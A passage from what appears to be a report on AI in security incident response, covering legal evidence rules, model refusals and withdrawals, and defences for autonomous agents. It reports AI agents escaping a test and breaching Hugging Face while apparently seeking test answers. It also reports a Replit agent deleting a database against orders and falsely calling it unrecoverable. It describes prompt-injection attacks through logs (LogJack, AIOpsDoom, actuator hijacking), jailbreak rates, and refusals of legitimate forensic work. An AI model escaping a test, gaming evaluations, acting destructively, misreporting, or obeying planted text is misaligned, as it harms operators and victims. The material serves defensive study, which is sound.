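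A team can also test its analysts with planted errors, as it tests its models. Suppose it mixes 20 false claims, each citing a real but irrelevant log line, into a batch of 180 claims from the model. If the analyst rejects 14 of the 20, the catch rate is 70%, though with so few planted claims the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 88%. At a 70% catch rate, if the model made ten errors of its own in the batch, about three probably got through. The software must track the planted claims and delete them afterwards, and the test is safer in an exercise than in a live incident.

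### What courts require

An organization that sues or helps to prosecute an intruder may have to defend its findings in court. In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires an expert's opinion to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that the rule already covers an expert who uses AI to reach a conclusion. It does not clearly apply when someone offers the AI's output without an expert, for example through an employee who typed in the question and printed the answer.

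Other rules deal with authenticity, meaning whether a record is what the party claims it is. Rule 901(b)(9) accepts evidence that a system "produces an accurate result", and Rule 902(13) lets a written certificate authenticate a computer's output. A company could use such a certificate for its sign-in logs, but the certificate would not establish that a model had interpreted the logs reliably.

The committee, which Judge Furman chairs, drafted Rule 707 to close the gap. The rule would apply the standards of Rule 702 to AI output that a party offers without an expert, if the same output from a person would count as expert opinion. The revised draft of May 2026 would also require the party to notify the other side in advance. The party would ordinarily have to supply an expert to explain how the system produced the result, but in exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof, such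 as convincing validation tests.

Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the public could comment on the first version from August 2025 to February 2026. In May the committee decided not to proceed for now, and in June the Standing Committee above it sent the rule back for more study. Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the committee planned a small fall conference on the draft, and that the American Bar Association opposes the rule as redundant. Groups including the American Civil Liberties Union told the committee that parties already present AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* says officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. Bloomberg Law's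 *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

The draft is still a useful guide to the questions a judge might ask under Rule 702. Its explanatory note suggests considering whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, which records it keeps and deletes, whether someone can reproduce or audit the output, and whether independent evaluators have had access. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the note advises that courts usually reject it unless an expert can show a low error rate.

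A hosted model's output would be hard to reproduce if the provider has since changed or withdrawn the model. The company in the example would be better off if its expert relied on lines 48,211, 48,390 and 51,007, the short program that checked them and the analyst's written reasons. The expert could explain each of these under cross-examination, and the other side could run the program on the same copy of the logs. The company should still keep the prompts, the model's version and its full output, including the claim about cleanup.ps1, because the other side may ask what else the model got wrong.

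## Refusals, withdrawals and fallback models

If a model becomes unavailable or refuses a request, responders get no findings to check. In the summer of 2026, users lost access to leading hosted models in both ways. In June, a US government order led Anthropic to shut off its two newest models for 19 days. In July, Anthropic's models refused much of the analysis Hugging Face requested after the attack on its systems, so Hugging Face did the work with a Chinese open-weight model instead.

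### How Hugging Face responded

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from a security test, and the company believes they were looking for the test's answers. They entered through the system that processes user-uploaded datasets, collected login credentials and spread to several groups of internal servers.

On July 27 Hugging Face released a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). According to its summary, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the attacking agents took about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13, in some 6,280 clusters. Responders reconstructed these actions from the agents' logs, retrieved from an outside server the agents had used as a base, so the agents had written much of the evidence themselves. In a post for SANS, Rob T. Lee describes records full of agents'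 monologues and test code that looked like rootkits, malware that hides an intruder's presence.

Hugging Face credits AI with detecting the intrusion. It uses language models to sort security alerts, and the link between several alerts exposed the attack. But no one acted on the alerts quickly. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by an Italian IT company, reports that several security tools produced signals during the attack, but nothing combined them or raised their priority in time. By noze's daily counts, about two thirds of the actions took place on the weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that signals didn't reach responders that quickly that weekend.

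Staff contained the intrusion by disabling the component the attackers had entered through and cutting off the attackers' access to the internal network, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* (2026). They also fixed the underlying flaw, revoked the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. No account of the incident credits a language model with any of these steps.

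AI made a difference in the investigation, which is also where the hosted models failed. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that the team first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". According to noze, the safeguards did not distinguish between analyzing an exploit and launching one. The team then ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2, published by NVIDIA, on Hugging Face's own machines. An earlier part of this report discusses whether to trust that model's weights.

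The model helped decode the attackers' scrambled commands. Agents then read the whole log to rebuild the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. That is plausible, because a person who spent one minute on each of the 6,280 clusters would need about 105 hours, or 21 hours each for a team of five, and a scrambled command could easily take longer than a minute. But the company hasn't published an error rate for the analysis.

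### What the refusals cost

In *The safety penalty*, an essay for Cisco's security research group Talos, Bianco (2026) writes that the switch to GLM-5.2 delayed the response. Hugging Face's first disclosure reports no delay, and EconoTimes notes that, according to the timeline, the model's work came after containment. The refusals therefore probably gave the intruder no extra time inside the network. For the same reason, Xinhua, China's state news agency, gave GLM-5.2 too much credit when it presented the model as helping to resolve the crisis.

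They could have done harm later in the response. According to noze, a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that the decoded logs revealed. A company that stopped at the plain search would have missed the rest, and any password or key it failed to replace might have let the intruder back in. Hugging Face also began replacing credentials more widely as a precaution, which would have included some of those that a plain search missed.

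Switching to GLM-5.2 also had a security benefit the team hadn't been looking for. Hugging Face ran the model on its own machines, so the working credentials in the logs never left the company. If the hosted models had processed the logs, Hugging Face would have sent those credentials to an outside provider during the breach.

### Why a provider turns responders away

A responder who asks a model what a piece of attack code does has to send the same code as an attacker who wants to improve it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor the conversation for potentially harmful cybersecurity work, stop the main model from responding when they detect it. They block plainly dangerous requests, such as one for a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as a request to find flaws in a program. They also block some requests that are probably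 harmless.

Anthropic calls that last group a safety margin. It protects against jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to get past the safeguards. Most jailbreaks get a user only slightly past them, so if the classifiers start blocking well before the dangerous requests, the user still doesn't reach anything dangerous. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and it expected legitimate users to find the result frustrating.

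A better classifier could make fewer mistakes, but it couldn't eliminate them. If ten criminals and 990 defenders paste in the same attack code, a classifier can't tell them apart from the text alone. Blocking everyone turns away 99 defenders for each criminal. A provider might still choose to do that, because one criminal can attack many victims, while most of the defenders would lose a few hours. Hugging Face wrote that its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

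Bianco argues that safeguards suited to the general public are "a bug" in a security team's tools, because every refusal sends the analyst back to manual work while the attacker picks a model that doesn't refuse. He describes a refusal bias, in which models tuned to refuse attackers also refuse the people who analyse attacks.

Refusals also affect teams that aren't under attack. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter in a DeepLearning.AI newsletter, describes how Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol both refused a team's security requests, including one to scan the software OpenWorker. Anthropic classes requests to find flaws as ambiguous, so its classifier was probably working as intended. This case suggests a second American provider might not have helped Hugging Face much, though scanning for flaws is a different task from analyzing attack logs.

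### Measuring refusals before an incident

"A large part" is too vague for another team to plan with, and Bianco advises organizations to monitor how often their models refuse. A company can measure this with the same closed cases it uses to test accuracy. Each request should contain the real commands and malware from the case, because a model may accept a summary without the attack code but refuse the original. If a model refuses 6 of 40 requests, its refusal rate is 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 29%.

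A low rate can still stop an agent. If an agent has to make *n* requests to finish a task, and the provider blocks each one with probability *r*, independently of the others, the chance of finishing without a refusal is

(1 − r)ⁿ

If a model refuses 5% of requests and refusals are independent, the chance that it answers all 20 requests is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. In practice the refusals won't be independent, because they will cluster in the records that contain exploit code, which often show how the intruder got in.

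Software that sends thousands of records to a model can also hide refusals. If 3% of Hugging Face's 6,280 clusters had been blocked and the program had silently skipped them, the final report would have lacked 188 clusters and might still have looked complete. The program should therefore check that the number of records sent equals the total answered, refused and lost to errors, and it should give a person a separate list of the refused records. At five minutes each, reviewing 188 clusters would take one analyst almost 16 hours.

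When Fable 5's classifier blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. A person will see the notice, but an automated pipeline may record the reply as Fable 5's. The team would then be relying on a model it may never have tested for that job. Logging which model produced each answer avoids this.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of vetted partners for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable identify software flaws that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

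The order came at 5:21 p.m. in Washington on Friday, June 12, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States, and took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they connected, so it shut off both models for everyone that day. A hospital relying on either model during a breach would have lost access that evening without notice.

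Anthropic complied but argued that other public models could find the same flaws, and that a standard this strict would essentially stop every leading company from releasing models. In its later tests, several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic ran those tests itself, though it reports that it reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon.

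All of Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available, as Fortune (2026) reported the next day. The government lifted the order on June 30, and Fable returned on July 1. The gap from June 12 to July 1 was 19 days, which Bove (2026) rounds down to two weeks in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Some customers may have waited longer, because Anthropic promised to restore Fable on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services only "as quickly as possible".

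Before Fable returned, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. A security team that had measured Fable's refusals on June 10 would have needed to measure them again in July. The intrusion at Hugging Face began eight days after Fable returned.

Most companies plan for outages, the more familiar way to lose a hosted service, but a withdrawal can last much longer. A provider whose service works 99.5% of the time is down for about 44 hours a year. A nineteen-day withdrawal lasts 456 hours, more than ten years' worth of outages at that rate. A backup plan that assumes the service will return within a few hours won't work if a government orders the withdrawal.

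A customer can also run out of allowance. When Fable returned, most subscribers could use up to half of their weekly limit on it until July 7, after which they needed separate usage credits. A team that fed a week of logs to a model on an ordinary subscription could hit such a limit on the first night. It helps to know in advance who can approve extra spending at night.

### Verified access

If providers refuse responders because they can't tell who is asking, they could check identities beforehand. Anthropic does this through Project Glasswing, which gives selected defenders access to its Mythos models. Glasswing partners used the first of these models to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to the Anthropic report *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI has a similar program for vetted users,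 Trusted Access for Cyber.

Verified access gives a qualifying team the most capable models with fewer refusals, and the team doesn't have to buy or maintain hardware. The safeguards stay in place for everyone else, so the provider gives up little of the protection that refusals are meant to provide.

The June order exposed a weakness in this remedy by shutting off Mythos 5 along with Fable. Vetted status did help some customers regain access sooner. On June 26, up to five days before the public regained Fable, the government approved Mythos 5 for a group of US organizations, which Bove puts at over 100 companies and federal agencies. On June 30, Anthropic was still working to extend access to its foreign partners. A company outside the United States therefore has more reason to plan for a withdrawal, as does an American company whose night analyst is a foreign national.

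Governments may also decide which models the public can use. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at launch. Under such a limit, a company without approval can't use the model at all.

Approval takes time, so a breach is a bad time to apply for it. Lee writes that "an exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." He is right if the organization starts the process only after the first refusal. His remark doesn't really apply to an organization that already has approval and has tried its account on real malware, which is in a much better position.

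Before relying on approval, a company should ask the provider some dull questions:

- Does the approval cover the separate account that responders keep outside the company's sign-in system, or only the main one?
- Can an outside forensic firm use it on the company's behalf?
- Will automated monitoring suspend the account if it suddenly starts sending large amounts of malware?
- Which data must the provider keep? Anthropic required 30 days' retention for ordinary use of Fable, partly to study jailbreaks.

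The answers matter more than the program's name. A suspension in the first hour of a breach would leave the team in the same position as Hugging Face in July.

### A model on the organization's own machines

The other remedy is to run an open-weight model in-house. Hugging Face recommends having one "vetted and ready before an incident" to avoid refusals and to keep credentials from leaving the organization. DeGrazia's *When Frontier Models Say No* makes the case from a forensic examiner's point of view. A local model keeps evidence private, has no provider rate limits, and can be cheaper for reading large volumes of data. Axios put the running cost of GLM-5.2 at roughly half that of Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5.

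The people making these recommendations have something to gain. Hugging Face distributes open-weight models, DeGrazia teaches a course on using them in forensics, and Lee helped write the industry post-mortem he praises, as he acknowledges. DeGrazia still advises against using only local models, and notes that many workflows can switch between local and commercial ones. The July incident supports their main point, since the safeguards had no effect on a model running outside the provider's control.

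Hardware cost is an obvious objection to running a model like GLM-5.2 locally. Forkast describes it as a "mixture-of-experts" model with 744 billion parameters, which means it uses only some of them for each piece of text, but the machine must still hold them all in memory. They take up about 1,490 gigabytes at 16 bits each, or about 370 gigabytes at four bits, as in the copy Hugging Face used. The model also needs working memory for the text it is reading. An ordinary office computer has far less memory than either version requires.

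A reader who commented on Hugging Face's disclosure asked what smaller organizations should do, and whether a model with 27 billion parameters would be "enough". A reply said that four of NVIDIA's small desktop AI computers can run GLM-5.2, but nobody answered the original question. The four computers, with 128 gigabytes each, would have enough memory for a four-bit copy of the model, although they might read a large log slowly. Cyber Triage, which sells forensic software, suggests models that run on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory. It warns that these models are slower and reason less well, but says they could still be better than no AI. They may also be the easiest to fool with planted text, as the tests on forensic evidence found.

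The skill to run a fallback model may be harder to acquire than the hardware. Bianco, who argues for this remedy, concedes that building and running a leading model in-house is unrealistic for most security teams. He points out that Hugging Face could switch in the middle of an incident because hosting open-weight models is its business. A regional bank whose staff had never started one would probably spend the first day of a breach troubleshooting drivers and error messages.

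Bianco also argues that open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning, but the evidence varies by task. GLM-5.2 roughly matched the leading American models at investigating incidents but did much worse than GPT-5.5 on CAISI's hard security puzzles. The gap may matter little for sorting and summarizing logs, but it could matter a lot for working out an attack that nobody has seen before. In that case, a team might use the open-weight model for most of the reading and a hosted model for the few hard cases that contain nothing secret.

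### The argument from misuse

A model that never refuses requests from defenders won't refuse the same requests from criminals. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to test GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, and got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers conclude that the release of GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious users can do, though they accept that defenders can also benefit. Claude's developer, Anthropic, competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, but anyone can download GLM-5.3 and repeat the tests.

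This is a strong argument about whether a developer should release such a model. It is a weaker argument against a hospital using one after the release, because criminals have the weights whether or not the hospital downloads them. The hospital's own risk is that an employee or an intruder misuses its copy, and it can limit that risk by locking up the machine and recording who uses it.

A change in the law could still stop an organization from using a model it has downloaded. Forkast reports that GLM-5.2 has an MIT licence, which allows commercial use. But the United States was considering a ban on open-weight models, and if the ban covered use as well as distribution, a hospital's lawyers might not let it switch on a working fallback.

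### Which failures each fallback survives

A fallback helps only if it is in a separate failure domain from the first choice, meaning that whatever disables the first choice leaves the fallback working. An older model from the same provider would have been a good substitute for Fable in June, but that fallback failed in July because Opus blocked the work too. The table compares three kinds of fallback for a team whose first choice is a hosted model.

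| Why the first choice is unavailable | Another model, same provider | Another provider's model | Own model, isolated machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government order against named models | Worked in June 2026 | Works unless the order covers it | Works |
| Refusal to analyse attack code | Failed in July 2026 | Uncertain | Worked in July 2026 |
| Outage at the provider | Probably fails | Works | Works |
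| Suspended account or spent allowance | Probably fails | Works | Works |
| No internet connection | Fails | Fails | Works |
| Power or hardware failure in the company's building | Works from elsewhere | Works from elsewhere | Fails |

The last column applies only if the fallback model is isolated. Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own infrastructure soon after an intruder had held administrator rights over several groups of its servers. Its first disclosure doesn't explain how the team kept the model separate from the machines under investigation. A company with fewer machines should keep the fallback entirely off its normal network, with local accounts that don't use the company's sign-in system and instructions on paper.

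No single fallback covers every cause in the table. A team whose first choice is a hosted model, and who can afford only one fallback, should probably choose a model it runs itself, because that covers the most causes. A second hosted account costs very little to add and would help if the building lost power.

### Enough hardware

The team can work out how fast the fallback must read from the size of its logs and the time it can wait:

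required speed = tokens to read ÷ time available

The company that found the 2 a.m. sign-in has three million log lines, or 150 million tokens at about 50 tokens a line. To read them all in eight hours, the model must process about 5,200 tokens a second. If an ordinary search program first removes 19 of every 20 lines, the model needs to process only about 260 a second, and much cheaper hardware might be enough. The search might also remove the line that matters, so the team should test it on closed cases before buying the cheaper hardware.

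A product's advertised speed may be based on a short question. Models slow down when they have a lot of text to process, so the team should time the real task with real logs and as many analysts using the model at once as in an incident.

### Measuring the switch

An organization that stores a fallback model in advance also needs to know how long it takes to bring into use. A drill should measure the time from when the hosted model refuses a request to when an analyst has checked the fallback's first finding against the logs. The figures below are invented, except the one for the digest, which uses the speed Kliukovkin measured on a modest cloud disk.

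| Step | Model in storage | Model already running |
|---|---|---|
| Recognize the refusal and decide to switch | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Copy the logs to the isolated machines | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Compute the digest of 370 gigabytes | 53 minutes | Done beforehand |
| Load the model | 5 minutes | Done beforehand |
| Get a first finding and check it | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Total | 103 minutes | 45 minutes |

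On the Saturday of the July attack, the agents took 7,677 actions, or more than five a minute. At that pace, an intruder would take about 550 actions while the team brought the stored model into use, or about 240 if the model was already running, though most of the agents' actions in July failed. An intruder who has lost network access can't take any actions, so containment should never wait for the switch to the stored model.

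In this example, computing the digest takes up more than half of the delay in the slower case. A faster disk would shorten that step. The team could also start the check as soon as it suspects a breach, before any hosted model refuses a request.

Deciding to switch can take longer than ten minutes if the team hasn't agreed on a rule. Analysts tend to reword a refused request more than once, which wastes time, and the provider's monitoring may flag this as an attempted jailbreak and suspend the account. A simple rule is to move the task to the fallback after the second refusal, and to keep using the hosted model for work that it still accepts and that is safe to send.

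### The Cloud Security Alliance's schedule

On July 23 nearly 700 security chiefs joined a call about the incident, organized by the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance. Four days later it released the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), the document that Lee helped to write. A press release from the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) gives its schedule:

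| When | What an organization should do |
|---|---|
| This week | Set up a response team for AI agents, with an executive in charge. List the high-risk agents. For the riskiest, block outgoing connections by default and add an independent emergency shutdown. Reduce credentials that are always active. Confirm that the logs capture everything agents do. |
| This month | Introduce detection that links activity across agents, accounts and systems. Confirm that an AI model, including a tested open-weight fallback, can analyse malicious code during a live response. Test rapid recovery from known-good images. |
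| This quarter | Hold an exercise covering an attack by an agent, an agent of one's own that attacks someone else, a model's refusal during forensics, several breaches at once and rapid use of tokens. Issue an interim standard on agents' accounts, spending limits and evidence. Bring agents' identities into normal access management. |

Most of the first week's work concerns agents the organization runs itself, because a test at one company had caused a breach at another. Work on the fallback model comes in the first month. The alliance recommends treating it like an incident-response retainer, a contract under which an outside firm agrees in advance to help, so that nobody has to buy anything during a breach.

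A month is little time for a company that must order servers. It could meet the deadline with rented machines and replace them later, provided its responders can reach those machines without the company's own sign-in system. Until then, responders could use a small model on a spare laptop, which would take an afternoon to set up and might at least explain an unfamiliar script. The alliance also warns about evidence fabricated by the attacking agents, and Hugging Face had a great deal of it, so the errors planted in test cases should include fabricated evidence.

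### Working without any model

Every fallback in the table can fail, so the plan should end with a procedure that uses no AI. Hugging Face's containment is a good example for the first part of that procedure. Cutting a server's network connection or disabling an account requires a list of people who may order it, a way to reach them by phone, and an administrator's account that the intruder doesn't control.

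The investigation will be slower, but saved searches can make it manageable. A team can write them in advance for questions that come up in almost every breach, such as which accounts are new, which logins came from unfamiliar addresses, whose permissions changed and where large amounts of data went. If the searches reduce the example company's three million lines to 2,000, two analysts who spend ten seconds on each line will finish in under three hours. The searches would have found backup2, the account that helpdesk3 created at 2:14 a.m. They wouldn't decode scrambled commands like the ones at Hugging Face, so the company would need a specialist for that, perhaps from an outside firm on retainer.

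The team should practise this on a closed case once a year, with every AI tool switched off, including the assistant built into the log platform and the agents that sort alerts. Some tools will be hard to switch off because staff have forgotten they are on. The exercise also shows how long the analysts need to reach the important findings by themselves. If switching to the fallback takes 45 minutes, waiting for the model is worthwhile when the analysts would need four hours, but if they would need only half an hour, they should start reading without it.

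## Letting AI act during containment and recovery

A team that uses an AI agent has to decide which changes the agent may make to the team's systems on its own. An analyst can check a finding before anyone relies on it, but a wrong command takes effect as soon as the agent sends it.

### Advice and action

*PocketAgents* (2026), a design for defensive agents, requires a recommendation to specify a definite action, target and scope before it can change anything. "Block the suspicious host," for example, doesn't specify which host to block, whether to cut it off from the internet or from the whole company, or for how long. The agent investigates and fills in a structured report, a separate file limits what the agent may request in it, and ordinary software enforces the limit.

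Closing an alert is also an action, because it can end the response even though it changes nothing on any server. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a large company's network and had language models sort the alerts. The models removed about 90% of the false alarms but dismissed 31% to 44% of the attacks they saw. Canale then added fixed rules that sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts and limited which other alerts the model could close. With these rules, Gemini 4 dismissed none of the 25 attacks left to its judgment in three simulated networks, but it dismissed four attacks in three new networks.

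### How far an action can be undone

| Action | How to undo it | What the company may lose anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Block a network address | Remove the block | Traffic from customers who share the address |
| Disable an account | Enable it again | The user's work, or overnight jobs that run under the account |
| Isolate a server | Reconnect it | Whatever the server would have done in the meantime |
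| Change a key or password | Issue another one, since the old one may be stolen | Any service that still uses the old key, until someone updates it |
| Restore a backup | Return to a copy made just before the restore, if there is one | Data and evidence newer than the backup |
| Delete data | Recover it from another copy, if there is one | All of it, if there is no other copy |

*SENTINEL-RL* (2026) lets an agent take reversible actions alone, such as ending a live session, but requires a person's permission to wipe data or destroy a credential. The agent must also supply a script to reverse each action it proposes. Before any containment action, the software tests the command on a simulated copy of the network to check what else would stop working.

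These safeguards have limits. The agent that chose the action also writes the script to reverse it, so the team should test such scripts beforehand. A simulated network can reveal a dependency only if someone has recorded it. Some reversible actions also cause harm that can't be undone. A hospital can reconnect its medication server in a minute, but by then nurses may have worked without it for half an hour.

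An agent may also be wrong about whether its actions can be undone. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the software investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no changes. The agent told him he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded. A team should use its own drills to learn what it can restore.

### From planted text to commands

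An intruder can plant text in a log that changes a model's conclusions and, if the model can run commands, leads it to change the company's systems. In *LogJack*, Shah tested this with 42 pieces of cloud data, mostly logs and error reports. Thirty-two contained a planted command and ten were harmless.

Eight models acted as debugging assistants that could read the data and run commands, and each model saw each item five times. The test software intercepted every command before it could run. The table shows how often a model's first dangerous command was exactly the planted one, with and without an instruction to report findings and make no fixes. The last column shows how often a model that was free to make fixes issued a dangerous command after reading harmless data.

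| Model | Free to make fixes | Told not to make fixes | Harmless data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 0% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The instruction worked well for seven models, but Llama still issued the planted command in almost a third of trials. Removing the command tool would have stopped all eight from issuing it. Llama's results on harmless data also show that an agent can be dangerous even when nobody is attacking it.

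Sonnet never issued the planted command, but it issued some other dangerous command in 19.4% of the trials with planted text and in none of the trials with harmless data, so the planted text probably influenced it. Gemini once identified a planted command as suspicious, removed the part that would have sent data out, and issued the rest.

These models are older than the best ones of late 2026, which may do better. But a company might well keep an older open-weight model like Llama as its fallback. Filters may not help much. Microsoft's filter caught one of the 32 planted commands and Google's caught none, although both recognized the same commands when they appeared outside a log.

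### Attackers who start the agent themselves

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, attacked agents that find and fix faults in online services. Their tool, AIOpsDoom, needs no password or inside knowledge. It works in four steps:

1. It explores the service's public pages and notes details such as the version of the web server.
2. It sends faulty requests, so that the error logs record a plausible but false cause and a harmful remedy.
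3. It causes enough errors to set off an alert, which starts the agent.
4. The agent reads the logs and adopts the remedy, for example by installing an old version of a program with a known flaw. The attacker can then exploit the flaw.

The tests covered two agent designs, running GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, on three demonstration services with three harmful remedies. The attack succeeded in 90% of 180 trials. The better agent design with the better model still failed in about 82% of its trials. Ten ordinary prompt injections, which told the agent to ignore its instructions or play a role, never worked.

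A trial counted as a success if the agent proposed the harmful remedy, so the figure covers advice as well as action. Agents often added accurate details to the false diagnosis, such as the exact software version in use. These details would probably make the remedy more convincing to an analyst who had to approve it.

To set up AIOpsShield, the researchers' defence, the defender runs the same tool with a harmless marker and records every field where the marker appears. Software then replaces the contents of those fields with labels before the agent reads them. The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one username failed fifty times. Every attack failed against this defence. In 36 runs of ordinary maintenance tasks, the agent succeeded 17 times with the defence and 18 times without it.

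The defence misses any field the defender failed to find, and it can't protect an agent whose tools an attacker has altered. It also hides text that an investigator may need as evidence, so it suits an agent that repairs systems better than one that investigates a breach.

Nguyen tested a similar attack on a working security system that sent a model's decisions straight to the firewall, and called the attack actuator hijacking. The attacker only had to create activity that the system would log. The system took a harmful action in three of eight scenarios, and in one of those three it blocked its own network gateway, the device that connects it to other networks.

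Nguyen's defence accepts a target for an action only if trusted software extracted it from a specific field of the record. It rejects addresses that appear only in free text or in the model's reasoning. This reduced hijackings to none in eight trials, but that result is still consistent with a true rate as high as 31%, and Nguyen tested only one model in one installation. An extracted field can also be false, since some network protocols let a sender forge the source address. An intruder could forge the gateway's address to get an agent to block it, so a company also needs a list of addresses that no agent may block.

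*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* describes a system that restricts the command itself. The model picks from a closed list of actions, and ordinary software builds the command from a template and checks each part. In live tests, these checks stopped commands that had the wrong target or no longer matched the intended action. The model can still choose a permitted action for a bad reason, however.

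### A rule for acting without approval

Suppose an alarm is genuine with probability *p*. Let *L* be the loss that an automatic action avoids if the alarm is genuine, and *C* the cost of the action if the alarm is false. Acting automatically is worthwhile when

p × L > (1 − p) × C

or, equivalently, when *p* is greater than C ÷ (C + L).

*L* should include only the harm that would occur while the company waits for a person, because the person could still take the same action later. Suppose the company that found the 2 a.m. sign-in needs 30 minutes to get an answer from its on-call analyst. The figures below are invented.

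| Action | Loss avoided (L) | Cost if the alarm is false (C) | Act automatically if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable the helpdesk3 account | $40,000 | $1,000 | 2.4% |
| Isolate the payroll server | $40,000 | $20,000 | 33% |
| Isolate the sign-in system | $50,000 | $500,000 | 91% |
| Wipe a suspect server that has no backup | $1,000 | $2,000,000 | 99.95% |

Isolating a compromised server would already stop the intruder, so wiping it would prevent almost no further loss. A company therefore has little reason to let an AI agent delete anything during containment.

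A company needs an estimate of *p* to apply the rule. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) put four models in charge of 40 simulated incidents each. Whenever the models acted, they identified the real threat, but they often also acted against innocent targets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took at least one wrong containment action in 45% of incidents, and GPT-5.2 did so in 82.5%. The models looked at trusted evidence about the target before only 38% to 54% of their containment actions.

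The models took about 0.43 wrong actions for every correct one, so roughly 1 ÷ 1.43, or 70%, of their actions were correct. With *p* at 70%, isolating the payroll server has an expected benefit of $28,000 and an expected cost of $6,000, so the agent should act. Isolating the sign-in system has an expected benefit of $35,000 and an expected cost of $150,000, so the agent should wait for a person.

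These were models from early 2026. An average over many actions may also be far from the figure for one kind of alarm, and the scoring didn't penalize a model for failing to contain an attack. A company could use its own closed cases to estimate *p* separately for each action it is considering.

### When the intruder can write the alarm

An intruder who can set off the alarm can change *p*, which the rule treats as fixed. Suppose the payroll alarm sounds 20 times a year and 19 of those alarms are genuine, so *p* is 95%. An intruder then learns which log entries trigger it and forges 80 alarms in one night. Only 19 of the year's 100 alarms are now genuine, so *p* falls to 19%, below the 33% needed to isolate the server. For that night's alarms, *p* is close to zero. An agent that still used 95% would keep isolating the payroll server.

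In general, if *r* alarms are real, *f* are honest mistakes and *a* are forged,

p = r ÷ (r + f + a)

An organization can estimate *r* and *f* from past records, but the attacker chooses *a* and can influence *C* by choosing the time and the target. A single forged alarm on payday could cost much more than the $20,000 in the table.

If strangers can write the evidence behind an alarm, the company should allow only automatic actions whose total cost it could afford even if every alarm were false. For example, it could let an agent disable up to five ordinary accounts an hour. If wrongly disabling an account costs $1,000, forged alarms could cost the company at most $5,000 an hour. An intruder might use up the limit so that the agent couldn't disable the account the intruder was using, so the system should call a person as soon as the agent reaches the limit.

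In *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC*, Addington (2026) built such limits into a system called Agent-Lock. It calls in a person when an agent takes more than three medium-risk actions within a minute. It never lets an agent isolate or shut down the most critical systems, including the sign-in system, whatever appears in the logs. It treats any machine missing from the company's inventory as critical.

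Addington tested Agent-Lock on 50 synthetic incidents. Without it, the agent took a wrong or harmful action in 14% of cases with odd but harmless activity, and in 22% of cases with planted instructions or forged evidence. Agent-Lock reduced both figures to zero and took an average of 54 milliseconds per check, but it blocked 6% of valid responses. Its protection depends on a correct list of critical systems, which the intruder must not be able to edit.

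### Trusted tools that failed without an attacker

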